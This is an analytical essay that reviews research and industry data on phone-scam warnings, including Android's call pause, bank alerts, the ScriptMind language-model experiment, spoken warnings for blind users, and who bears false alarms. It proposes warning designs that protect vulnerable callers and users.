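Google says the 30-second wait helps break the "spell" of the scam. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator on scams in which victims make the payment themselves, offers a reasonable psychological argument for this. Scammers create panic to keep people thinking quickly and emotionally, and a delay gives victims a chance to think more slowly and carefully. Cooling-off periods for finance contracts follow the same logic.

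Some evidence also links urgency to payment. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) examined 37 encounters with job scams, 16 of which led to a payment. Payments were heavily concentrated in encounters where the scammer applied time pressure. The sample is tiny, though, and the finding doesn't show that a pause would have prevented any of the payments.

The main problem with Android's pause is that the scammer can keep talking during it. Research with scam victims by the British consumer organisation Which? found that scammers coach people past their bank's warnings. Victims often questioned the caller or tried to check the story, but this didn't protect them once they believed it.

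Android could make the wait more useful by muting the caller for those 30 seconds. The customer could then read the warning in silence, and the muting would only slightly inconvenience a genuine helper.

### What experiments and banks have measured

The best experimental evidence comes from *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023). In an online experiment, 8,958 British adults completed three payment tasks in a simulated bank app. One request was fraudulent and two were legitimate, and participants had an incentive to tell them apart. Some versions of the app had prominent buttons to cancel the payment or save it for later. Others showed warnings mainly when a payment looked risky.

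| Version of the app | Fraudulent payments made | Legitimate payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bank app | 22% | 57% |
| With cancel and postpone buttons | about 10% | about 43% |
| With warnings targeted at risky payments | No significant change | about 65% |
| With both | 4% | 50% |

The buttons accounted for most of the reduction in fraudulent payments. Text warnings about how much money the user could lose reduced these payments by only 18%, and they no longer had a significant effect when the fraud came in the third task. They had no effect on a fake demand for overdue tax, the task most like an impersonation call. Akesson and colleagues suggest that fear of legal trouble may have outweighed fear of losing money. The combination of buttons and targeted warnings still cut fraudulent payments in that task from 17% to about 3%.

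Participants spent about the same time on the tasks whichever version they used. The buttons may therefore have worked by giving people an easy way to stop, without making them think longer. If so, the red "End call" button may matter more than the 30-second wait. The experiment can't show whether it does, because postponing was optional and no scammer was on the phone urging participants to continue.

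When fraud is rare, measures that stop only a small share of legitimate payments, as in the table, can still stop far more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempted payments are fraudulent. At the experiment's rates, buttons and targeted warnings would stop about two fraudulent payments and about 69 legitimate ones. In practice, they would probably stop fewer legitimate payments, because participants knew that some requests might be fake and may have been unusually cautious. Android's three conditions should reduce that number much further, since people rarely open a bank app while sharing their screen with a stranger.

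Banks have used payment warnings on real customers, but their figures are harder to interpret. National Australia Bank (NAB, 2023) reported that customers abandoned 12% of payments after a real-time prompt in its app. NAB said that between October 2024 and March 2025, customers abandoned payments worth more than A$195 million after an alert. The bank stopped or recovered another A$48 million that was going to scammers.

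It isn't clear how much of the 195 million would have gone to scammers. Some customers may have given up on a genuine purchase or paid in another way, and others might have changed their minds without an alert. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that the highest monthly total of 2024 was 26 million dollars in December, which could partly reflect Christmas shopping. These figures also come from alerts, not enforced delays.

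Surveys are mixed on whether people would accept longer delays. NAB found that 40% of Australians were "extremely willing" to have slower payments in return for better protection. In a British survey reported by Finextra, 75% of adults doubted that delaying some payments for up to 72 hours would prevent fraud effectively. Only a third said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying, which is a good reason to use a screen that people can't dismiss immediately.

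Google has published much less than NAB. It says the British pilot helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. It has not said how many people saw the warning, how many waited and carried on, or how many of the ended calls were scams. The "thousands" could therefore include customers who hung up on a real support technician. Google promised to assess the pilot before a wider release, but it has not published the results.

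### More privacy, but less help from strangers

These protections need very little information. For the 30-second warning, the phone only has to detect that a call is in progress, that the number is not a contact, that the screen is shared and that a certain app has opened. It doesn't need a transcript, so the scammer can't avoid the warning by changing his script or language. Turning this protection on by default is therefore much easier to justify than turning on Scam Detection by default.

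The wait is also a small inconvenience compared with the losses it might prevent. Victims in the UK lost £65.9 million to scammers posing as police or bank staff in 2024, across 7,202 cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's report, or about £9,150 per case. If the wait saved one victim in ten, it would prevent an average of £915 in losses per scam. If we value the user's time and annoyance from an unnecessary wait at £5, the wait would be worthwhile whenever more than about one in 184 interrupted calls was a scam. Both the success rate and the £5 are assumptions, but even a fairly ineffective pause can be worthwhile.

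These measures mainly inconvenience people who need remote help. Calls with contacts are exempt, so people can still help their grandparents over the phone, as Android Authority points out. But a technician from a software company or a volunteer from a charity will often call from an unsaved number. A 30-second wait is a minor nuisance for their clients. The blocks are worse because clients can only get past them by ending the call.

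Blind users could be among the people most affected. Some apps that help them use a phone need accessibility permissions, and Google mentions no exception for trusted apps. A user who calls an app's helpline for help setting it up might have to hang up to grant them, and lose the instructions they need. Screen blanking could also prevent a sighted helper from reading a payment page to a blind user.

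Saving the helper's number in advance should solve some of these problems, though not for a helpdesk that calls from many numbers. Android could make the exemption for saved contacts safer by ignoring contacts added during the call or shortly before it. Users could put longer-term helpers on a separate list, with a day's delay before the exemption starts. The delay would make the list hard to exploit for a scammer who needs the money the same day.

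Android could also drop the screen-sharing condition so that the bank call would trigger a pause, but this would interrupt everyone who checks their balance during an ordinary call. The bank's app could target the pause better, because the bank knows whether the customer has paid an account before and whether the amount is unusual. Revolut's app can already detect that a call is in progress. A bank could delay only large first payments to an account during a call. This would delay the transfer of the savings to the "safe" account, as well as a few genuine payments such as deposits to builders, but those can usually wait until the call ends.

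## The ScriptMind experiment: one warning or a running explanation

When a bank app makes a customer wait 30 seconds, the customer looks at a warning while the "fraud officer" keeps talking. Whether the wait helps depends partly on what the warning says and when it appears. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of warning, which predicts what the caller will say next. The researchers, from Korea University, the Korean National Police Agency and Inje University, concluded that running predictions keep people suspicious and that a single warning does not. Judging by their figures, though, one well-timed warning seems to have worked almost as well.

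### Predicting the scammer's next line

The predictions are possible because organised scammers follow a script. Kim and colleagues used 571 real calls, recorded between 2015 and 2019, in which scammers posed as prosecutors. Two crime profilers labelled the purpose of the scammers' lines, such as confirming the victim's name or threatening punishment. Certain purposes followed others far more often than by chance. In 135 places, for example, the scammer asked the victim to state their name for the record, then immediately asked about the people or accounts in the supposed crime.

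The researchers cut the calls into pieces that stop partway through. They paired each piece with the scammer's next line and an explanation of what he was trying to achieve. They added an equal number of legitimate conversations, in which a police officer summons someone for an interview, for a total of 22,712 examples. They then trained several small language models on these examples.

In one call, the scammer asked whether the victim had ever visited a certain bank branch or lost a wallet. The best trained model predicted that he would next say he needed to find out whether the victim had sold the account or had their identity stolen, which was almost exactly what he said. Before training, the same model predicted that he would repeat the question about the branch.

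In the proposed app, the prediction appears on the screen during the call, and the user can compare it with what the caller says. Evidence that users can check themselves may be harder to dismiss than a bare verdict. But a correct prediction is good evidence of a scam only if a genuine caller would probably have said something else. Correctly predicting that the caller will ask the user to move their savings is much stronger evidence than predicting that he will ask them to confirm their name, because every real bank does that too. In the daughter call, a correct prediction that she will ask for money wouldn't show that the call is a scam, because a real daughter might also ask.

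### How many legitimate conversations the models flagged

The study's false-positive figures are shares of all test items, including the scams, so they understate how often a model flags a legitimate item. This is clear from the results for one untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had 50% accuracy, 50% false positives and no missed scams. It must have called everything a scam, and half the items must have been legitimate. The full set of examples is also half legitimate, so the false-alarm rate among legitimate items is about twice the published figure.

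The three commercial models averaged 0.24, which means they flagged about 48% of the legitimate conversations. The best trained model scored 0.01, or about 2%. The table shows the doubled figures.

| Model | Legitimate conversations flagged | Scam items missed |
|---|---|---|
| EEVE-Korean 10.8B, trained | about 2% | about 2% |
| EXAONE 2.4B, trained | about 12% | about 2% |
| Llama 1B, trained | about 12% | about 4% |
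| GPT-4o | about 20% | almost none |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about 58% | almost none |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 66% | almost none |

The 2% result comes from a model the researchers intended for a secure police server. The two smaller trained models in the table, which they considered for phones, flagged six times as many legitimate conversations. A third phone-sized model flagged about 6% of them but missed nearly half of the scam items.

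The commercial models are old by late 2026, and they had no training for this task. The comparison shows that the right training can make a small model much better, but it is a poor guide to how today's large models would do.

The legitimate conversations were also very narrow. In both examples that Kim and colleagues print, a Sergeant Lee Cheol-soo rings about drunk driving and arranges an interview on a Friday. A model could learn to recognise such calls and still flag a real bank or debt collector. Even a 2% false-alarm rate would be too high for everyday calls, because so few of them are scams. If a phone judged each call five times, with an independent 2% chance of error each time, it would raise at least one false alarm on nearly 10% of legitimate calls.

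The predictions were often only partly right. An AI judge scored how well the predicted lines matched the meaning of the real ones, and the best model averaged 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4o. The judge's scores agreed well with those of two human experts. On a real call, a wrong prediction could reassure the user that the caller isn't following a scammer's script.

### The experiment with people

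Kim and colleagues recruited 98 adults aged 20 to 59. Eight took part in a preliminary test, and the main analysis covers the other 90, in three groups of 30. Everyone wore headphones to hear actors speak the same 40 lines of a scam call from a fake prosecutor, and read them on a tablet. The researchers had told participants the caller might be a scammer or a real prosecutor.

The first group got no warning. The second saw one warning in the fourth stage of the call, when the caller asked for financial information. Throughout the call, the third saw predictions of the scammer's next line, along with the message "Warning!! This is a scam call" and the police logo, and heard an alert tone.

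After each stage, participants rated the caller from 1 to 7. Scores of 1 to 3 meant they thought the caller was an investigator, 4 meant "not sure", and 5 to 7 meant they thought the caller was a scammer. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing differences between the groups at least as large as those observed if the warnings had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05.

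| Stage of the call | Running predictions | Single warning | No warning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduces a fake case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 | .512 |
| 2. Says the victim is involved | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 | .159 |
| 3. Sets up a recorded "investigation" | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 | .346 |
| 4. Asks for financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 | .039 |
| 5. Announces a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 | .024 |

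Suspicion fell in all three groups until the third stage, although the caller had already accused the listener of involvement in a crime. Even people who had repeatedly seen a message labeling the call a scam averaged only 4.63, not far above "not sure". Suspicion then rose sharply when the caller asked about money, including among people who got no warning.

### One warning did almost as well

The groups differed significantly in only two of the five stages, and in both the single warning came very close to the running predictions, with a gap of 0.27 points in stage 4 and 0.10 in stage 5. Kim and colleagues did not test these two groups against each other, but a calculation from their published averages and spreads gives p-values of about .50 and .84, so the differences could easily be chance. But with only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a real advantage of up to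 about one point for the running predictions.

The researchers' claim that a single warning had no significant effect rests on an unsuitable comparison. They averaged each person's suspicion over the whole call and found 5.13 with the warning and 4.73 without it (p = .339). But the warning did not appear until stage 4, so three of the five scores in that average came before it. The warned group was more suspicious than the group without a warning by 0.77 points in stage 4 and 1.20 points in stage 5, so the effect had not worn off by the end of the call. The same kind of calculation gives p-values of about .07 and .02 for these differences.

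There is some evidence for the researchers' broader conclusion. Suspicion changed significantly differently across the stages in the three groups (p = .031), and the group with running predictions had the highest average suspicion in every stage. Its largest leads over the single-warning group were in stages 2 and 3, before that group had seen its warning. Those leads were not significant, but they suggest that an earlier warning might help. A better test would show one group a single warning in stage 2.

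The experiment also can't show that the predictions caused the extra suspicion, because Kim and colleagues describe the police logo and alert tone only for the group that got the predictions. They also chose accurate predictions, so participants did not see the errors the model would make on a real call.

Suspicion is also easier to produce in a conference room than on a real call. Participants expected a possible scam, and even those without a warning started with a suspicion score of 5.07. Their anxiety stayed below the middle of the scale. The experiment included no genuine call, so the warnings might have made people equally suspicious of a real prosecutor. The researchers planned to analyse people's intention to end the call but report no results for it, so the experiment doesn't show whether suspicion would lead people to hang up.

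### Early warnings are often wrong, and late ones may be useless

The ScriptMind experiment used warnings that were always correct. On a real call, the phone must either warn early on weak evidence or wait for more. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* shows the downside of waiting. Its detector classified the call after every turn, at first as only "fraud" or "safe". It flagged a legitimate airline call about rebooking a flight as fraud at the 15th line, because the agent mentioned a payment.

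The researchers then let the detector answer "uncertain". It now waited until the end of the airline call and correctly labelled it safe. With one of the language models, ERNIE, precision on invented calls rose from 70% to 85%, while the share of scams it caught fell from 100% to 94%. The gain was much smaller with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The alarm also came later in a call from a fake police officer, moving from the 6th line, when he talked about credit card fraud, to the 10th, when he asked for identity card details.

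No users took part, so the "right moment" in the title is a goal rather than a finding. The researchers worry that people will find an early warning hasty and a late one useless. An assistant could avoid some of this by showing a quiet note at the 6th line and a full alert at the 10th, which is still before the victim had read out the details.

How much time the phone has to warn the user depends on the scam. In *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026) used 5,645 synthetic Chinese scam calls to test whether software could forecast what a scammer would ask for. In 40 test calls, the scammer gathered information before demanding money. In the best result the researchers highlight for these calls, the software raised an alarm at least one scammer turn before the demand 75% of the time. One turn may last only a few seconds, but that is enough to show a sentence.

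In another 27 calls, the caller demanded money without asking any questions first, as in the daughter call. A different model gave an early alarm in 93% of these, but in only 18% of the slower calls. The samples are small. All the calls were scams, so the results don't show how often the software would interrupt a genuine call from a daughter.

The forecasts could also help the assistant choose a response. Lee and colleagues suggest blocking password entry when the scammer wants information and blocking payments when the scammer wants money. The wording of an alert should also depend on what the scammer wants. For someone about to read out a code, "Don't read out the code" is much more useful than "possible scam".

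### Do explanations help people judge?

Two experiments with text chats tested explanations on genuine conversations as well as scams. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) showed 78 people four scam chats and four genuine ones. Some participants also saw a scam score and a prediction of what a scammer would write next, which was supposed to look out of place in a genuine chat. These participants recognised 97% of the scams, compared with 88% for the others, and mistook slightly fewer genuine chats for scams.

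This is encouraging, but the help was unrealistically good. The researchers set the scores by hand, knowing the right answers, and wrote the predictions by paraphrasing the real next message. Since participants saw both, the experiment can't show whether the predictions helped beyond the scores alone. Nearly all the improvement came from a job scam. The fake-authority scam, which is closest to the bank call, was so easy that people hardly needed help.

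*Making Sense of Scams* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts triggered by suspicious words with running hints that showed how closely the two people in a conversation matched in wording and in meaning. The researchers had found that, as the request for money approached in real romance scams, the two people's wording stayed about equally similar but their meanings became less similar.

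Thirty people judged 20 chats. Of the chats they called scams, 56% really were scams when they had no help, 59% when they had word alerts, and 81% when they had the full hints. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but the increase in confidence was. With the full hints, people began to feel sure around the 8th round of messages instead of the 11th. Greater confidence without a real gain in accuracy would be dangerous, because a confident user is less likely to call the bank and check.

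### How scammers talk victims out of a warning

None of these experiments had a scammer who could respond to the warning. Real scammers often prepare the victim for it before it appears. Koury (2023), in *Bank of America imposters renew Zelle scam, telling victims 'ignore fraud warnings'*, reported that fake bank staff told customers to expect a fraud alert and ignore it. When the alert arrives, it confirms what the caller said. By then, the scammer has already used ScriptMind's technique of making a prediction that comes true.

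Scammers also turn victims against the people who might help, and get them to deceive the bank staff who could stop the payment. Ulster Bank lists "We're investigating fraud by bank staff" among scammers' usual lines. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, a fake fraud officer told a 73-year-old woman in Boston that she would have to "lie a little to the bank" about why she was withdrawing money.

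In the ScriptMind study's prosecutor script, the caller isolates the victim by forbidding them to discuss the case and saying that other voices or background noise would make the recording worthless in court. An alert tone would give him an excuse to have the victim turn the assistant off. Kim and colleagues point out that if the assistant warns that he is a fake prosecutor, he can threaten legal action or send forged court documents.

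Some scammers coach the victim throughout the payment. ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026) describes customers who came into the Australian bank's branches wearing headphones, or with a phone in their pocket, so that a scammer could tell them what to say. The bank sees this mainly in investment scams, after days or weeks of preparation. A bank impostor has less time to win the victim's trust but is already on the line when the alert appears.

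People who are exhausted, distracted or under severe stress won't study a long explanation, and many of the 20 victims interviewed for Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams* were already in that state when the scammer contacted them. One was caring for her sick father when a scammer posing as her daughter messaged her. She wondered what the money was for, but felt she couldn't look into it just then.

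Arguing with them may not work either. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026), a study of posts on Reddit and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba, found that relatives' warnings often fail while an older person still trusts the scammer, and that confrontation tends to end in anger or denial. Many of those scams relied on long relationships, so the finding may not fully apply to a ten-minute call. Still, it is a reason to word an alert as criticism of the caller's demand rather than of the user's judgement.

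### What an alert should say, and when

In the bank call, the phone should show a quiet note as soon as the caller mentions fraud on the account. It could read, "A real bank will never ask you to move money to keep it safe." This doesn't hinder a real fraud officer, because he won't make that request. If the caller is a scammer, the customer gets the warning before he asks them to move money, and perhaps before he tells them to ignore any alerts.

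The phone should give the full alert as soon as the caller asks for money, a code or access, without waiting for the customer to act. For the bank call, it could read: "This caller asked you to move your savings. Banks don't do this. He may tell you to ignore this message. Hang up and call the number on your card." The first sentence gives the reason for the alert, as KT's newest version does, and is true even if the caller is genuine. The third gives the customer a reason to distrust the caller if he does say to ignore the message. The last tells the customer what to do, and the Payment Systems Regulator recommends that warnings include a prominent instruction like this. Nobody has tested this wording, and the third sentence may work less well if the scammer has already told the customer what the phone will say.

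*It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026) proposes another kind of warning, which explains the emotional tactic while the scammer is using it. This idea is also untested, and it seems a poor choice for the main message on a phone call, because "this caller is frightening you" would also be true if the caller were the real daughter. In the daughter call, the assistant should suggest only the family code word and a call to her saved number.

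The assistant should repeat the alert only when something changes, such as when the caller makes a new demand or the customer opens the bank app. In the ScriptMind experiment, one warning still had an effect in the next stage of the call, so there is little evidence that constant reminders justify the interruptions. A second alert when the customer opens the app is easier to justify, because the scammer may have spent the minutes since the first one giving the customer reasons to ignore it.

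## Spoken warnings and the users who lose most from mistakes

The alerts described so far are mostly text on a screen, sometimes with a siren or vibration. A blind user can't read them, and a sighted user with the phone at their ear may not look. A phone could speak the warning instead. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024) tested this by phoning people with mock scams.

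### Mock scam calls to 72 people

The researchers called 36 legally blind people and 36 sighted people without telling them beforehand, then debriefed them and asked for their consent. They used two common scams, one offering a lower interest rate and the other about the person's Social Security number, which a thief can use to steal an identity in the US. Both told the listener to press 1.

A third of the participants got the scam call with no warning. Another third first heard a short spoken warning, and the rest heard a "contextual" one that also described what the call was about.

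Only two people pressed 1, both of them blind users who had heard the contextual warning before the Social Security scam. One pressed it because of a problem with their screen reader, the software that reads a phone's display aloud. The other believed the warning and pressed 1 on purpose, to waste the scammer's time and keep him away from more vulnerable people. Neither was fooled, so a system that only counted key presses would have wrongly recorded two victims.

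Despite the paper's title, these results can't show that the warnings stopped anyone. Of the 48 people who were sent a warning, 19 heard it live, and 17 of those hung up. But none of the 24 people in the group without a warning pressed 1 either, so a warning could not have lowered that number. The results also don't suggest that warnings backfire. Two-thirds of the participants were in the warned groups, so two people picked at random would both come from those groups 44% of the time.

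The groups were also too small to rule out a useful effect. Even if 10% of people would press 1 without a warning, there is about an 8% chance that nobody in a group of 24 would. To have a good chance of detecting the effect of a warning that cuts compliance from 10% to 5%, a study would need about 430 people in each group to hear the call. If only 40% answered, as in the warned groups here, researchers would have to phone about 1,100 people per group. That is feasible, since Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) called 3,000 people in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*.

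The participants' opinions are more informative than the count. Both blind and sighted people found the contextual warning a powerful cue, and thought it would protect them well if combined with the "Scam Likely" label that some phone networks already show. Sharevski and colleagues also discussed privacy with them, because something has to analyse a call before a warning can describe it. Other problems that came up were mislabelled legitimate calls, a doctor who rings from a blocked number, and distrust of artificial voices. That distrust is a problem for spoken warnings, because the phone would normally use an artificial voice too.

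A warning is also much easier to deliver before a recorded message than during the bank call. In the bank call, the phone has little evidence until the "fraud officer" asks for the savings, so it would have to talk over him.

Sharevski also led a follow-up on a scam closer to the daughter call. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair and called the other from what looked like the first person's number. The calls were highly persuasive, and the participants saw no immediate defence except a code word. The study had 14 participants and didn't compare warnings, so it can't show whether a spoken alert would have helped, but it suggests that the very low compliance in the first study came partly from the scams used there.

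### Alerts that some users can't use

A spoken warning can help blind users, but they may have to listen to the caller, the screen reader and the warning at the same time. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of how screen readers cope with login checks, identifies conflicts between phone calls and screen readers as a problem designers need to resolve. It also recommends giving visually impaired users enough time to listen and act before a request expires. A blind customer who gets Android's 30-second warning in the bank call has to hear it, find the "End call" button and ignore the "fraud officer", all at once. Muting him during the wait is therefore especially useful.

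A missed warning could be especially harmful for these users because they often can't check a face or a picture instead. One participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* pointed out that visual identity checks are inaccessible to blind people, which leaves them relying on voices that AI can imitate.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing users may miss a siren or a spoken alert. *UbiHearo* (2026), which surveyed 100 of them about everyday sounds such as alarms and shouted warnings, found that existing tools tend to miss brief sounds in noisy places. It also criticises alerts that only label a sound, because users then have to work out what to do under time pressure. The study wasn't about scam calls, but a phone that only vibrates and shows "possible scam" has the same fault. If the user is reading live captions of the call, the phone could put the warning and the instruction to hang up in the captions,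 where they are already looking. A vibration that the phone uses for nothing else would also help.

People with cognitive impairment may need a different kind of warning. Neither the spoken-warning study nor the ScriptMind experiment examined them, so designing for them is guesswork for now. Someone with a poor memory might understand an alert but forget it by the time the caller asks for money five minutes later. For that person, repeating one short instruction at the moment of payment makes more sense than giving a detailed explanation early in the call.

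### Who gets the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread among users. KT's false alarms on debt-collection calls are the clearest case. Suppose a phone flags 0.1% of ordinary calls but 2% of collection calls. Someone who gets 100 ordinary calls a year would see a false alarm about once every ten years. Someone who also gets ten collection calls a month would see more than two a year. These rates are invented, but they show how people behind on their bills could find an app useless even if it seemed almost perfect to most customers.

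A person in debt who has learned to ignore the assistant's scam alerts may also dismiss one about a fake debt collector. They may have little in the bank, but losing the rent money can do more harm than losing part of a large savings account.

Patients face a similar problem when a hospital calls from an unsaved or withheld number. Someone waiting for a test result cannot follow the standard advice to ignore unknown callers, and answering exposes them to more scammers. Google's first beta analysed the kind of call a doctor makes from a withheld number. Google and KT have not published figures showing whether hospital calls trigger more false alarms than other calls. A short warning would usually do little harm, but ending the call could make a patient lose an appointment that took months to get.

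A false alarm can also harm the caller, who cannot dismiss it. In a survey after Tu and colleagues' fake tax calls, some recipients said a foreign accent had made them more suspicious, according to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019). The survey is evidence only about listeners, but a detector could make the problem worse if it transcribes some accents badly and then classifies the garbled text, or if its training recordings of scammers contain many speakers with one accent. A nurse or a real bank employee could then find that people keep hanging up, without learning why. Neither Google nor KT has published error rates by accent.

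People who speak through a synthetic voice could face the most extreme errors. One example is a man who makes calls with a clone of the voice he lost to illness. A detector that catches 90% of synthetic speech would flag about 90% of his calls. If the phone warned only when the words were also suspicious, and the word check wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate calls, the phone would flag about 0.9% of his. An alert that reads "This voice may be computer-generated" would be accurate for those calls, but "suspected scam" would wrongly accuse him.

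People with unusual natural speech may face the same suspicion. Bhatti and colleagues varied the pauses and disfluencies in their AI clips to test how they affect listeners. Nobody seems to have measured how synthetic-voice detectors classify callers who stammer or speak slowly after a stroke, and a company should find out before it lets a voice check trigger anything stronger than a note.

### What older people lose when the phone misses a scam

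Making the phone more cautious for everyone would reduce these errors, but some of the same people would then lose the most from a missed scam. A retired person who loses their savings, for example, usually can't earn them back.

*I Don't Think It's a Scam* cites FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024. That total covers much more than phone calls, and it doesn't show that older people are more likely to be fooled than younger ones. Someone else filed more than 16% of the reports to the FTC about people aged 80 and over, so many of the oldest victims may appear in the figures only if a relative notices. In a survey of 4,293 internet users aged 50 and over in China, 3% said they had lost money to online fraud.

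박 reports that scammers posing as institutions accounted for 57% of South Korea's phone-scam cases in 2025 and 79% of the losses, according to police totals. The average loss was about 74 million won per case, against 27 million for other phone scams. The totals are not broken down by age.

Older people are not all hard to warn, though. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* analysed 13,082 Reddit posts about scams on older people, most of them scams that relatives had noticed. Where a post recorded the older person's reaction, 68% described resistance or continued contact with the scammer. That average combines very different scams:

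| Type of scam | Older person resisted or stayed involved | Stopped before any loss |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 90.7% | 14.4% |
| Investment | 86.3% | 13.8% |
| Impersonation of an organisation or authority | 31.5% | 57.7% |
| Phishing or account takeover | 28.2% | 46.9% |

The share of scams stopped before any loss was even higher in posts about scammers impersonating relatives, at 65.6%. So a warning has a much better chance of working during the bank call or the daughter call than after months of online romance. The figures probably overstate how well warnings work, because they include people who spotted the scam by themselves. Without those people, overall resistance rises from 68% to 77%. People also choose what to post, so none of these percentages is a success rate for the population.

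Scam victims rarely recover their money. Only 5.5% of the Reddit posts that mentioned an outcome after a loss reported recovering any of it. Victims can also be left in debt. One person on Baidu Tieba wrote that a relative had borrowed to pay for a supposed cure-all course, and that creditors then came to the family's home six or seven times.

AARP reports that nearly nine in ten older people in a 2025 University of Michigan poll were concerned about AI-enabled scams. Yet researchers have hardly tested warnings on older people. The ScriptMind experiment included no one over 59, and only eight of the 72 people in the aural study were 60 or older. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* reports two user studies with 145 participants in total, only two of whom were 65 or older. A company has to test its alert with 80-year-olds to know whether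 it works for them.

Under the expected-cost rule, two users can need different responses to the same call, even when the estimated probability of a scam is the same. A pensioner with her life savings in one account might want the phone to interrupt early, while a patient on a transplant list might want it never to end a call. The phone can't safely infer these preferences from someone's age or health, and guessing would be insulting, so it should ask.

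### Relatives, banks and a robot that answers the phone

An assistant can give stronger help by telling someone else. On 25 November 2026, LG Uplus added a feature to its ixi-O app that texts relatives when the app detects a suspected scam call. The user registers the relatives in advance (정, 2026, *LG유플러스, 보이스피싱 의심땐 가족에 문자로 알린다*). Until then, ixi-O had warned only the person on the call (정, 2026, *LG유플러스, 보이스피싱 감지 시 가족에 즉시 알림*). SK Telecom already had a similar service.

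Texting a relative has a big advantage over alerting the user, because the scammer isn't talking to the relative. In the daughter call, the text might even go to the real daughter, who would know at once that the caller was a fake. In the focus groups by LaRubbio and colleagues, many residents said they already checked suspicious messages directly with trusted relatives.

A call from someone posing as a parent's daughter may end before the relative sees the text alert, for example because the relative is in a meeting. If the relative does ring, the parent is already on the phone, and the caller can tell them not to pick up. Text alerts suit fake bank calls better, since the "fraud officer" needs longer to talk the customer into a transfer.

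False alarms are also more embarrassing when they reach the family. If LG Uplus's alerts were only as precise as the lowest estimate for KT's, about three in four texts would be about legitimate calls, some of them from debt collectors. A father who has hidden his debts from his children might have to explain the call, even if the text contained only the words "suspected scam".

A bank can act on the same information without telling the family anything. According to 김 (2026), in *LGU+, 우리은행과 보이스피싱 막는다…‘익시오’ 위험정보 실시간 연계*, LG Uplus agreed in October 2026 to pass ixi-O's risk signals to Woori Bank, which uses them in monitoring unusual transactions. The bank can see whether a large transfer to a new account follows the call, and it can delay the payment, which a daughter at work can't do. The user has to accept that the bank learns about their calls.

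A machine could also answer the phone first. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Operator*, built a small home robot that takes internet calls and passes on only those it classifies as safe. A language model, GPT-4o, talks to the caller to find out what they want. Software transcribes three minutes of the conversation, looks for words such as "bank", "account" and "police", and sorts the matching sentences into four groups. If at least half fall into the three groups the researchers treat as fraud, the robot announces "Fraud warning" three times and keeps the caller talking. Otherwise, it displays "Call is safe" and tells the user to answer.

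An older person who gets constant scam calls might well want a system like this, because the scammer never gets to speak to them. This version isn't ready. The researchers report no user test and no error rates, and they built the four groups from 1,217 sentences in online posts about fraud. Even the "safe" group consists largely of advice on avoiding scams, such as not clicking on links in emails, so the system never learned what a call from a hospital or a grandson sounds like.

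GPT-4o is instructed to assume it is talking to scammers, stall them and reveal nothing, which makes things worse for genuine callers. A nurse with test results would have to get through three minutes of polite evasion, and a daughter whose phone is about to die might be cut off before then. If a scammer does get through, the user picks up a call that the system has just described as safe. A better version would put saved and verified callers straight through, ask unknown callers for their name and reason for calling, and never promise that a caller is safe.

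### Choosing help before the call

The argument for setting up stronger help in advance is that a frightened person on the phone will find it hard to ask for it. *모은 건 평생, 잃는 건 한 순간* (2025), a plan by the police in Gwangju, South Korea (광주경찰청), describes people over 60 as ideal targets because they have more assets and are less able to respond. It argues that many don't know about the available protections or can't use them, so giving advice isn't enough and someone should carry out the protective steps for them. This approach makes sense for features like Google's Scam Detection, which are off until the user finds the setting and turns them on. With the owner's agreement, a bank clerk or grandchild could do this in a minute.

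Waiting until a scam is under way makes cooperation harder. In the Reddit posts, families locked accounts or changed passwords in 33.3% of cases where the older person accepted the warning, but in only 8.9% where they resisted. Families monitored the person's phone or internet use in 6.9% of the cases where the person accepted the warning and 17.4% where they resisted. These are correlations, and the harder cases may have needed more monitoring. A family that agrees on a plan beforehand may avoid a fight over passwords while a scammer listens. One relative who had taken control of the accounts found that the scammer was coaching the victim to regain it.

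The opposing argument starts from an adult's right to private calls and bad decisions. Someone may not want their children to know about a debt, an illness or a new partner. One older woman on Reddit, warned that her online friend was probably a scammer, said that at least it was "someone that talks kindly to her", and asked to find out for herself. Even if her family was right about the friend, they weren't entitled to read her messages.

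Relatives can also be the thieves. Exploitation by carers and relatives was one of the six largest categories in the Reddit posts, and those posts mentioned attempts to isolate the victim more often than posts in any other category. Suppose a grandson has been taking money from his grandmother's account and is also her registered contact. Her bank's real fraud team rings to ask about the withdrawals, and the app mistakes the call for a scam and texts the grandson to step in.

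This danger is a good reason to alert the contact but give them no control over the account or the call. The user should choose the contact, who could just as well be a friend or neighbour, and should be able to name more than one. The phone should send a text only at the higher warning level, or when the user continues after an alert and opens a payment app. The text should say that a suspicious call is in progress and leave out the caller's number and words. The user should get a copy, so that nobody is watching them in secret.

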